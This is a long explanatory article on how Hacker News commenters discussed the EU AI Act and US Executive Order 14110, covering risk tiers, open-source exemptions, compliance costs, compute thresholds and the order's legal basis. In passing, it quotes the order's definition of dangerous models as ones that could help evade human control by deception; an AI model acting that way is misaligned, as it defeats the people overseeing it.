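# Hacker News discussion of the EU AI Act and US AI executive orders

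## What were the EU AI Act and the Biden order, and what can Hacker News threads show about them?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. The Biden order, formally Executive Order 14110, gave the US government instructions on AI. President Joe Biden issued it in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. People argued about both measures on Hacker News, a site where users, many of them programmers and start-up founders, post links and discuss them. A thread is a submission and the comments under it. The threads on these two measures show what people who write software for a living, or say they do, thought of AI regulation when it was new.

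### The two measures

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. *Artificial intelligence act*, an overview from the Council of the EU, the body that represents member states' governments, describes four levels of risk. Most systems, such as spam filters and video games, pose minimal risk, and the Act doesn't regulate them. Chatbots and image generators pose limited risk, and people must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses, such as recruitment, lending or medical diagnosis, and they are subject to most of the Act's requirements, including testing and human supervision. The Act bans uses at the highest level of risk, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with some exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Separate rules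 cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, like the large language models behind chatbots. All developers of these models must meet some transparency requirements, and those whose models pose "systemic risks" must do considerably more. Fines are a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, though small firms get proportionate treatment.

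Commenters were often arguing about a draft, so the dates in the table matter for reading the threads. The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The US dates come from a letter to Congress printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

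| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament strike a political deal on the AI Act |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
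| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |

The Commission proposed the Act nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, so people who commented on the proposal in 2021 were thinking of different technology and discussing a different text from those who commented on the deal in December 2023. The Act's requirements applied in stages after it entered into force. The bans took effect after six months and the rules for general-purpose models after twelve. The high-risk duties were due after two or three years, but a June 2026 law moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. That law grew out of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to simplify EU digital law. People who predicted the Act's effects between 2021 and 2024 did so before anyone had experience of complying with it.

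An executive order is weaker than a law of this kind. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for the US Congress, describes it as a written directive by which a president shapes policy. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has delegated, so a president cannot use one to create whatever rules he likes for private companies. A new president can generally revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, whereas a statute stays in place until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power.

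Most of the Biden order was addressed to federal agencies. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) sets out eight principles, on matters from security to workers' rights, and then assigns tasks with deadlines. The Secretary of Commerce, for example, had 270 days to produce guidelines for "red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws. The rule that worried developers most directly required makers of the very largest models to report to the government.

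Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and the revocation mentioned AI only in the title of Biden's order. By contrast, the EU institutions took from November 2025 to June 2026 just to postpone some of the AI Act's deadlines.

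### How Hacker News works

Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies, owns and funds Hacker News, though according to the site's *FAQ* the team that runs it is editorially independent. Any user can submit a link, and other users can vote it up but not down. Its score, in points, reflects those votes. Supporters and opponents of the AI Act may both upvote the same article, so points measure interest in a subject rather than agreement.

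The software ranks stories by dividing each one's points by a power of the time since its submission, so an old story needs many more points than a new one to hold the same place. Luck also matters. A few early votes can lift a story onto the front page, where more people see it and vote for it, while the same link posted a day earlier may have dropped out of view without a comment.

Stories can also fall in the rankings because users flag them for what they think are rule violations, moderators lower their rank, or software demotes what the site calls "overheated discussions". Outsiders can't easily tell how much this matters. *How Hacker News ranking really works (2013)* tracked the top 60 stories for several days and concluded that 20% of those on the front page carried some penalty. One penalty set in at 40 comments. *How ranking works* (2013), part of the same analysis, describes a story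 that dropped from fifth place to twenty-second as soon as it reached 40 comments, and another that vanished from the top 60.

Those measurements are thirteen years old and the thresholds may well have changed, but Hacker News deliberately holds back controversial stories. The moderator dang has explained that they attract many more upvotes than other stories and would otherwise take over the front page. AI regulation is the sort of topic this would affect, so a short thread about it may mean that few people were interested, or that so many were interested at once that the site held the story back.

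Hacker News' *Guidelines* also treat most political stories as off-topic unless they are "evidence of some interesting new phenomenon", and forbid using the site for "political or ideological battle". In practice the rule is less strict than it sounds. For example, dang told one user that political subjects are fine up to a point, and become a problem when an account exists "primarily" to fight about them. The moderators have occasionally been stricter. After the 2016 presidential election, they declared all political stories off-topic for a week and asked users to flag them, as Quartz reported in *Silicon Valley's premier news source is halting all political debate*.

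A law about AI is allowed as a topic because it is about AI, but the rule probably still affects how people argue about it. A commenter who simply distrusts governments or large companies has some reason to present the objection as a practical one about compliance costs or unworkable definitions. The technical objections in a thread may therefore not always be what motivated the people making them.

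### What a thread is evidence of

Threads are good evidence that people were making an argument on a given date. They often also show whether someone quoted the legal text in reply and whether the first commenter conceded. They don't reliably show how many people agreed.

Hacker News commenters are self-selected, on a site that already attracts people interested in start-ups and programming. One person can write twenty comments, and a reader who thinks the law is roughly fine has little reason to write any. Voting doesn't correct for this. Only users with enough "karma", roughly the net votes on their own posts, can vote a comment down. Downvoted comments fade to grey, and comments that users or moderators kill disappear from normal view unless other users vouch for them.

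Early comments probably set the tone, since they collect votes and replies before the others exist, but there is little evidence of this for Hacker News specifically. In a discussion of ranking methods, Lemmy (2020), an open-source project for running link-sharing sites, attributes an "overwhelming advantage" to early comments on Reddit, a much larger site of the same type. It rates Hacker News as far better because scores there decay with time. Decay should weaken the head start but can't remove it entirely, because the first few comments have already set the subject of the conversation.

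Many commenters may react to the headline alone, but nobody seems to have counted them. The closest evidence is a site rule against commenting on whether someone has read the article, under which users should write "The article mentions that" instead of "Did you even read the article?". The site probably wouldn't need this rule unless the accusation were common, and perhaps deserved. With the AI Act, even people who read a news story carefully had often read only a journalist's summary of a long legal text that was still changing.

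Threads also close to new comments after two weeks, so each one is a snapshot. When the final text appeared, commenters on the December 2023 deal couldn't return to the same thread to say whether they had judged it correctly.

### What developers said when somebody asked them

In *Developers' Perceptions on the Impact of ChatGPT in Software Development*, Vaillant, de Almeida and colleagues (2024) asked 207 software developers about regulation as part of a longer online questionnaire about ChatGPT. The developers chose from set answers and were then asked for their reasons. Of the respondents, 29% saw a need to regulate systems like ChatGPT, 24% considered it a possibility, 13% opposed any regulation, 8% worried that regulation would do harm, and 25% had no settled opinion.

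Vaillant and colleagues add the first two groups together and report 53% in favour. That seems generous, since considering a possibility is not the same as supporting it. If the people who feared harm count as opponents, 29% were firmly in favour and 21% firmly against, with about half the sample in between. Supporters still outnumber opponents on this stricter reading, even though a thread can look uniformly hostile.

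Sixty of the supporters gave reasons, most often effects on society (27%), followed by jobs and data privacy (20% each) and copyright (15%). Almost all the opponents who gave reasons said that rules would slow innovation. Developers who expected ChatGPT to cause layoffs were also more likely to want regulation, but experience and frequency of ChatGPT use made no detectable difference to support for regulation. So at least some of the support came from people worried about their own profession, and risk tiers and reporting rules do little to address that concern.

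The sample is a weak basis for judging Hacker News. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and through groups on LinkedIn, Facebook, Twitter, Discord and Reddit. More than half the respondents (107) were in Brazil, compared with 22 in the United States and 14 in Germany. About 90% were men, and 42% were 25 or younger. Respondents volunteered, as Hacker News commenters do, and Vaillant and colleagues accept that people with strong feelings about ChatGPT were more likely to take part. The question was about ChatGPT-like systems in general, with no mention of the AI Act or the Biden order. The survey is also dated, as respondents were complaining that the free version of ChatGPT had no information about events after 2021.

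Searches up to December 2026 found no newer survey asking developers whether governments should regulate AI, and no study measuring opinion on AI policy on Hacker News. Researchers have mostly asked developers about their work. The yearly Stack Overflow survey, the source for Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, tracks who uses AI tools. *From Obligation to Specification (2026)* covers the AI Act, but it examines how ready people are to comply and has 15 respondents.

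Studies of online discussion have also used other sources. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined newspaper articles and Twitter posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, and found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was one of the main disputes. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) covers 43,806 reports and requests about the code editor VS Code that users filed on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Those users wrote mainly about configuration, reliability and logging in, and comparatively little about wider risks. The venue evidently affects what people discuss, since someone reporting a broken tool has less reason to bring up legislation than someone in a thread about it.

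Two surveys of other groups are more relevant, but their results point in different directions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)* found that AI researchers were almost evenly split on immediate regulation, with 41% for and 40% against, while 66% of the public was in favour. But the question was about AI systems that have experiences, which are very different from hiring software. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* surveyed the general public in several countries and found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, while political ideology made no clear difference. Hacker News commenters tend to explain opposition to regulation there by saying that they understand the technology and the regulators don't. If the link between knowledge and support also holds for programmers, which nobody has shown, that opposition would need another explanation.

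## Did commenters think the EU AI Act would burden developers, and were they right?

Some commenters expected the AI Act to crush small developers and open-source projects, while others thought its requirements were reasonable. The critics were wrong about licences and mostly wrong about open-source software. Their argument about paperwork was stronger, because it costs small firms proportionally more than large ones. They were also right that parts of the law were vague. For example, two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission was still drafting guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

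The fullest evidence comes from June 2023 and October 2024, and one thread seems to date from the March 2024 vote. Searches found no readable thread on the April 2021 proposal, the 2022 warnings about open source or the December 2023 deal.

### The scare over open source

Much AI research depends on open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, so it put little burden on people who only published models. In 2022 the Council considered extending the law to general-purpose AI whatever its use. Open Future's *Brookings warns about chilling effects on Open Source AI development* (2022) reported that Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution called this harmful. Engler expected convoluted requirements that would endanger volunteers without making the use of AI safer. He preferred the Council's earlier idea of exempting open-source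 AI until somebody used it for a high-risk purpose. GitHub's position paper that October, *EU AI Act* (2022), made a related case, stressing how much European developers rely on sharing AI code in public. GitHub had a stake in the matter because 22 million of those developers were its users.

By May 2023 the fears had become much more sensational. A blog post called *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* claimed that the law would require licences for AI models and make open-source developers and GitHub liable for unlicensed ones.

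A commenter repeated those claims the next month in a thread (72 points, 74 comments) on a Stanford study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the EU AI Act?*, though the study had little to do with licences. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues picked twelve requirements from the European Parliament's draft and used public information to grade ten developers from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum score of 48. BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face, scored 36, while Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha each scored less than a quarter of the maximum. No developer complied fully, but the researchers thought it was feasible for them to do so.

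Other commenters correctly replied that the draft didn't mention licensing, and that the blogger had confused the duties for high-risk systems with those for foundation models. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the Act is built on Europe's product-safety rules, which are unfamiliar to many Americans. This makes the mistake easier to understand. Under those rules, a manufacturer generally has to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. For many products, the manufacturer carries out this "conformity assessment" alone. The process can look like licensing, although the manufacturer often doesn't have to apply to any authority.

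The blogger's claim about open source was more reasonable. Parliament's draft exempted most open-source components but expressly covered foundation models, even free ones, so a volunteer group releasing a large model would have had real duties. GitHub was in a better position because, under the same draft, making components available in an open repository did not count as putting them on the market. Open-source organisations still asked lawmakers that summer, in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, to make this clearer.

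Commenters in the June thread also argued over whether developers should have to report the energy their models consume. Parliament wanted models designed so that their energy use could be measured, and the Stanford researchers included energy disclosure in their grading. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models only have to record known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, and they may estimate it from the computing power used. The documentation goes to regulators on request, so there is no public energy label. This is probably not a serious burden for a company that can afford to train such a model, since it has to track its computing bill anyway.

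Some comments were also mistaken about how the EU makes laws. The draft commenters were debating was the Parliament's negotiating position, adopted that same month. Parliament can't pass a law without the Council, and the two had barely started negotiating, so anything in the June text could still change.

### What open-source developers got

Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that negotiators had largely excluded open-source models from the rules for general-purpose AI. Later that month Open Future called the result *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) because it combined the Council's terms with the Parliament's. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known free licences for creative work, was more pleased and found the changes promising (2023).

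The final Act has two separate exemptions, one of which covers AI systems, meaning finished applications. The Act doesn't apply to a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, falls under one of the bans, or has to be transparent about being AI, like a chatbot or image generator. A hobbyist who publishes an open-source spam filter therefore has no duties under the Act, but one who offers schools an open-source exam-marking system has the full set of high-risk duties.

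The other exemption covers open general-purpose models. Their developers don't have to write the technical documentation or the guide for companies building on the model. They still need a policy for respecting copyright and must publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, they have to publish the model's parameters and information about its design, and the licence must let people use, change and redistribute it. Charging for the model generally forfeits the exemption. Many open-weight models don't qualify because their licences restrict what some users may do, even though anyone can download them.

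No part of this exemption applies to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens comes to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

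A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can also argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks. These duties are substantial, and an open-weight developer might reasonably resent them, since it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But they fall on organisations that can pay for enormous training runs. The volunteers people worried about in 2022 and 2023 are far below the threshold.

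### "Basically every regulation" sounded sensible

Once the text was settled, commenters turned from open source to ordinary products. In a thread that seems to date from the March 2024 vote, one defended the Act as a way to stop companies from refusing someone healthcare, a bank account or a job because of a computer's decision. Another said that the people who had read the article liked the law, while those who hadn't were having a knee-jerk reaction. This description is partisan, but the commenter quoted two hostile comments that mentioned nothing beyond the headline.

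Many readers in the October 2024 thread came away liking the Act, even though the article they were discussing, Garicano's *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, called for its repeal. The article's main example was a start-up with an AI teacher. It listed fourteen things the start-up would have to do before release, from risk management to registering in an EU database.

Garicano had called the AI teacher an "obvious and good" use, but at least one reader didn't find it obvious. One commenter found "basically every regulation" Garicano complained about very sensible. This commenter argued that a hacker could use an AI tutor to talk directly to children who are supposed to trust it, and that parents who suspect a malfunction need records to check. Another comment mocked the idea that a good product couldn't survive an impact assessment, and a third pointed out that Garicano hadn't tried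 to show that education, hiring and policing were low-risk uses.

The critics in the thread had three main replies. One wrote that phrases such as "appropriate statistical properties" were unexplained, so authorities could target anyone they liked. Another, who had run a compliance start-up in the EU, complained of waiting months to meet officials who then didn't know the answer either. The third reply was that only the biggest firms, mostly American, could afford to comply, and that start-ups would build their products elsewhere and deal with Europe later. Garicano had made the same point by comparing the rules to requiring everyone who bakes cookies to buy a million-dollar machine.

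A self-employed software engineer, commenting under the article itself rather than on Hacker News, called the prospect "dreadful". A list of fourteen duties matters most to people who sell software alone or in pairs.

### A small firm with a teaching tool

Suppose two people in Lisbon build an app that marks pupils' maths exercises and picks the next exercise to suit each child. They sell it to schools and run it on a large language model rented from another company.

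The app is high-risk because the Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education, including those that use the results to steer a pupil's learning. An app that only drafted lesson plans for teachers wouldn't be on the list. A listed system isn't high-risk if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, but this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. An app that builds up a picture of each child's weaknesses almost certainly does.

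So Garicano was right about the category. The list of duties holds up less well:

| Garicano's list | What the Act requires of the Lisbon firm |
|---|---|
| Risk management system | Yes, including attention to effects on children |
| Technical documentation | Yes, though small firms can use a simplified form |
| Automatic logs | Yes |
| Human oversight and a "stop button" | Yes, or a similar way to halt the system |
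| Quality management system | Yes, in a simplified form for so small a firm |
| Authorised representative in the EU | No, only firms outside the EU need one |
| Assessment by an authority, with a certificate | No, the firm assesses the app itself |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No, that is the job of a school providing a public service |
| Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher | For small firms, whichever is lower |

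The last two "no" rows and the fine make the burden much lighter than in Garicano's version. The start-up's founders work through the requirements, sign a declaration that the app meets them, put the EU's CE mark on it and register it. They don't have to wait for officials to certify it, as they do in his version. Outside bodies mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A firm with revenue of €300,000 would face a maximum fine of €9,000 for breaking these rules, which would hurt but is far less than €15 million.

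Garicano's other example, an AI bank teller that two humans must supervise, is weaker still. The two-person rule applies to systems that identify unknown people from biometric data, such as face recognition in a crowd. It doesn't cover checking that a customer is who they claim to be.

Supporters made mistakes too. One thought the Act would let parents read an AI tutor's conversations. The firm does have to keep logs, but the Act gives regulators access to them and gives parents no general right to read them. A parent could ask the school to explain a decision that significantly affected their child, which is useful but much narrower than the access the commenter expected.

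In the thread that seems to date from March 2024, a commenter was thinking of adding emotion detection to an experimental learning tool and worried about the law. The worry was justified, at least for tools meant for schools. The Act bans inferring emotions in education except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission interprets this as covering inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. The Lisbon firm can slow down after four wrong answers in a row, but it can't use the webcam to detect that a child is frustrated. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a 2025 follow-up to Garicano's article, mentions the ban in passing. It also describes an American founder who had decided not to enter the European market with an adaptive teaching tool because it "would soon be illegal". A tool like that is legal if it meets the high-risk duties, but a misunderstanding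 can still keep a founder out of the market, which is a drawback of a law that people find so hard to read.

The rented language model adds little to the firm's work. The company that trained it has the duties for general-purpose models, including telling firms like this one what the model can and can't do. Extra training doesn't shift those duties to the Lisbon firm unless it is very large compared with the original training.

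None of it is urgent either, because education falls under the earlier of the two postponed deadlines, 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

### Vague duties and slow answers

The commenter was half right that the Act doesn't explain phrases like "appropriate statistical properties" any further. It does require that training data suit the people the system is for, and that developers look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it gives no numbers. The Lisbon firm can work out that it should test the app on dyslexic pupils, but not how many would be enough.

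The technical standards meant to supply this kind of detail came late, as did the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Act set a deadline of February 2026 for the guidelines, but the law firm Paul, Weiss was still describing new drafts in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, which covers changes published that July. The former compliance founder who complained that officials had no answers had described the problem fairly well.

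Uncertainty about the Act can burden even developers it doesn't regulate. In a thread about the Act's first bans, which took effect in February 2025, a commenter with a project that predicts avalanche risk from weather data couldn't tell whether the rules applied and planned to ask a lawyer before running it in the EU. Someone replied that the tool was high-risk because people would make life-or-death decisions with it. That reply misunderstood the Act, which treats a use as high-risk only if it is on a list or in certain regulated products, however dangerous it may otherwise be. Avalanche forecasts for skiers aren't on the list, so the developer probably had nothing to worry about, though a forecast that decided when to close a mountain road might be high-risk.

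Another complaint in the October thread was that European users were getting ChatGPT's improved voice features months late. The AI Act probably didn't cause this delay, because almost none of it applied yet. Garicano also conceded that Meta and Apple were blaming other EU laws for their own delays.

### What compliance costs

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so the figures people quote for their cost are forecasts. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value, which sounds bearable.

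But those figures assume that the company already has a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. In the 2021 study that the Commission ordered, Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. They guessed the hours each task would take and multiplied by a wage, so the estimates depend on those guesses. Even the low figure is nearly two-thirds of the Lisbon firm's annual revenue of €300,000, but it is about 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in €1 billion a year.

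The simplified version for very small firms, which lawmakers added after Renda and colleagues costed the draft, should bring this down a lot. With templates, two careful founders could perhaps finish the work in a few weeks. But much of the work is the same whether ten schools buy the app or ten thousand, so the critics were right that compliance favours large firms. Lawmakers seem to agree, since they have kept adding relief. The 2026 amendments extend some small-firm exemptions to somewhat larger companies, as SCL reported in *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

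More recent research also gives the critics some support. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, compared the Act with the EU's other digital laws for a European Parliament committee. They thought each law was well targeted individually but found that together the laws create "significant regulatory complexity". Their legal analysis does not measure spending, but it fits the teaching tool, whose makers must also follow data-protection law for every child's answers. Grimm, in *Let Europeans use AI*, objects that the Commission's plan for amending the Act left the main high-risk duties unchanged. Grimm also considers the possibility that many small developers will never hear of these duties and that national authorities will lack the staff to catch them, in which case the costs will fall mostly on conscientious developers.

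By early 2026, some developers on Hacker News were discussing how to comply. One post, *How are you handling EU AI Act compliance as a developer?*, asked whether people were preparing for the August 2026 deadline or waiting to see how enforcement went. The EU later postponed the deadline by sixteen months, so developers who waited avoided preparing earlier than they had to.

In January another developer had presented EuConform, in a *Show HN* post that got 62 points and 31 comments. It is a free tool that sorts a system into a risk category, tests the underlying model for bias and writes a report in the format the Act requires, all on the user's own computer. This could save a small firm some of the paperwork. The bias test relies on CrowS-Pairs, a collection of paired English sentences used to check whether a language model prefers stereotypes. The founders in Lisbon would still have to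 find out for themselves whether their app marks a dyslexic child's maths fairly, because CrowS-Pairs doesn't test for that.

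## How did Hacker News react to the Biden order and its revocation?

Many commenters thought the Biden order favored the big AI companies, and some also thought it was illegal. Most of their fears for small developers were wrong, because the order made companies report on enormous models and gave nobody the power to block one. The doubts about its legal basis were more serious, and no court seems to have settled them before Trump revoked the order. Searches found only one thread on the revocation, with about ten comments, mostly about prisons and deportation.

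The main thread on the Biden order dates from October 2023 and drew 334 comments. The White House released a fact sheet before the order, and several early commenters noted that they hadn't seen the order's text. The fact sheet was vague about who had to do what. Under its summary, companies would have to notify the government about "any foundation model that poses a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. One commenter asked what legal test could identify such a model, and another asked whether companies needed approval or only had to inform somebody.

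Some people liked parts of the Biden order. One found the limits on the government's own use of AI refreshing. In a follow-up thread, apparently from the first days of November, a commenter who had feared over-regulation thought that standards and testing environments "don't sound so bad".

### The dinner script

After the order's text was published, a commenter copied its definition of AI into the thread. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that humans set. Below it, the commenter posted a few lines of Python that answer "What should I have for dinner?" by picking pizza or ice cream at random, and wrote, "Oops, I made a regulated artificial intelligence!" Someone else wondered about scripts that call FFmpeg, a common video tool, and include a random number.

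The definition is broad. Biden's staff took it from an existing statute, and it goes on to describe systems that build models from what they perceive, a description that hardly fits a list of two foods. But meeting the definition created no duty to report. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) tied that duty to a much narrower term, "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the dinner script has none) and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control by deception.

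Another commenter objected to a definition of "automated system" that seemed to cover emailing a list of subscribers. The definition came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a separate White House document that the order mentions only as earlier work.

Companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's parameters and how the model did in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models and clusters counted. Until then, the threshold for most models was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the one in the AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10^23.

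### How long would one chip take?

One commenter thought the threshold was "not that high" and did the sum for a single H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, at 3,958 trillion operations a second:

10^23 ÷ (3.958 × 10^15 per second) ≈ 2.53 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 292 days

The arithmetic is right, but 10^23 was the biological threshold. The general threshold was a thousand times higher, so the same chip would need about 800 years to reach it.

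Even that is too short, because 3,958 trillion is a peak figure that assumes low-precision numbers and a trick that lets the chip skip some calculations. If the chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second in real training, it would take about eight years to reach 10^23 and nearly 8,000 to reach 10^26. A company with 16,000 of these chips could reach the general threshold in six months. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $140 million.

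Another commenter asked whether training a small neural network in an endless loop would eventually trigger the reporting rule. On one chip, that would take longer than a human lifetime.

No company announced that a model it released while the order was in force had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. A commenter in the follow-up thread guessed that the rule would cover GPT-4, but outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly twice as much computing as GPT-4 and was still well below the threshold. The first model to cross it was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released four weeks after the revocation. Outside estimates of the computing used to train it are as high as several times 10^26. Musk had announced in early January 2025, while the order was still in force, that the main training run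 was complete, so xAI was probably required to report it to the government.

Companies may also have reported on models they never released, since they had to report their plans. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that the public knew little about the test results the government had collected.

### Pulling up the ladder

Commenters in the main thread repeatedly raised regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the big firms they should restrain. One argued that an established company can easily meet a testing rule that takes a team of twenty, while a newcomer can't. Another quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and warned that a handful of companies would control AI if regulation killed open-source models. Meta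 also had a stake in the argument, since it was giving its own models away.

The boldest prediction was that Meta would be forbidden from releasing Llama 3 if it failed the government's safety test, leaving only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon able to release such models. No such test existed, and Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the much larger Llama 3.1 that July for anyone to download.

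The best reply was that newcomers already needed vast amounts of money. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic, the most recent company to become a major player, had started with a group of former OpenAI employees and raised $700 million in a year. No "scrappy genius in college" was going to build a leading model, with or without the order. This doesn't show that the order was a good idea, but it suggests the harm to competition was small, since a start-up that can spend $140 million on computing can afford to write a report about it.

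Another commenter doubted that the companies wanted regulation at all, arguing that technology firms can move money and staff to new products so quickly that they rarely need the government to protect a market. The commenter thought the companies had instead made a political deal with Biden that was "long on symbolism and short on real impact".

The critics would have had a stronger case if they had looked at biological models. On the same assumptions, a developer could reach 10^23 FLOP for about $140,000, which a small company or a well-funded university lab could afford. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale published in June 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP by the company's count. The definition's requirement of tens of billions of parameters would probably have excluded smaller biological models, but ESM3's largest version has 98 billion.

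In the follow-up thread, a commenter worried that ordinary developers might soon cross a fixed threshold, because chips had become a thousand times more powerful in ten years. Another quoted the passage that made the thresholds temporary and asked why people were "complaining about phantoms". The reply was correct about the text, though the power to update a threshold includes the power to lower it. When one person said the plans didn't seem to protect incumbents so far, another answered, "Give them a minute, an agency needs to exist before it can be captured."

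Other critics objected to measuring computing power at all. In January 2025 the Biden administration used 10^26 again in an export rule for advanced chips and models, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In a thread on the rule, a University of Rochester professor who had worked on AI for medical imaging posted a formal comment calling the approach misguided. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later called computing thresholds "a poorly thought-out proxy" for risk. The proxy is crude, since two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ a lot in what they can do, but it lets a company know before training starts whether it will have to report.

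### Did Biden have the authority?

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Several commenters thought this stretched the law. One called it "a leap" that probably wouldn't survive a legal challenge, and another argued that only Congress may regulate commerce and that the White House was doing so by decree. A third wrote that every other use of the act had been to keep production of something in the United States.

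Defenders replied that the act is very broad. One quoted a description of its powers over "scarce and critical materials" and suggested that if AI models didn't count as materials, the chips surely did. Another argued that Congress would effectively become the executive if it had to settle every operational detail.

The order's wording suggests that its drafters saw the difficulty. The stated purpose of the reports was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which treats AI as a supply to be secured, like steel or penicillin. The order's defenders mostly didn't mention the part of the act that best supports their case, which lets the government demand information from companies in order to assess the industries that defence depends on. A duty to report fits that power better than the power to control scarce materials. It is hard to say whether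 it fits well enough, because detailed reports on safety tests go somewhat beyond asking a factory how much it can produce.

### Testing and free speech

The most carefully argued legal objection was based on the First Amendment. A commenter wrote that requiring safety tests before a model's release would be "prior restraint", meaning that the government blocks speech before it is published. The commenter cited the Supreme Court's 1971 decision that let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and argued that if the government couldn't suppress those, it certainly couldn't suppress a language model.

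That would be a strong argument against a licensing system, but the order let companies publish a model whatever their tests found, as long as they reported the results. Until the government wrote its testing guidelines, they only had to report tests they had actually conducted. The commenter, writing before the text came out, expressly allowed for this and concluded that the order was "toothless".

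Others argued more loosely that code is speech. One relied on a lawsuit between AT&T's Unix business and the makers of BSD, a rival version of Unix, but that case was about copyright and trade secrets. Another comment quoted a better precedent, a 1999 ruling by a federal appeals court that the source code of encryption software is protected speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, though another appeals court took a similar view in 2000. Neither court decided whether the billions of numbers in an AI model count as speech.

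Some supporters misread the order as well. One replied that the government wasn't banning anything and only required companies to make AI safe "and prove how you did that". The reporting rule required companies to describe their safety measures, but not to reach any particular level of safety.

### The revocation

Six days before Trump took office, Hacker News users discussed another Biden order, this one on building AI data centres on federal land. Some thought its schedule was impossible because of environmental reviews and lawsuits, while others answered that car makers build factories in a year. One commenter pointed out that the next president could rescind it.

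Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 AI order, as he had promised during the campaign. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) reported that the promise was also in the Republican platform. The data-centre order stayed in force until Trump replaced it in July 2025.

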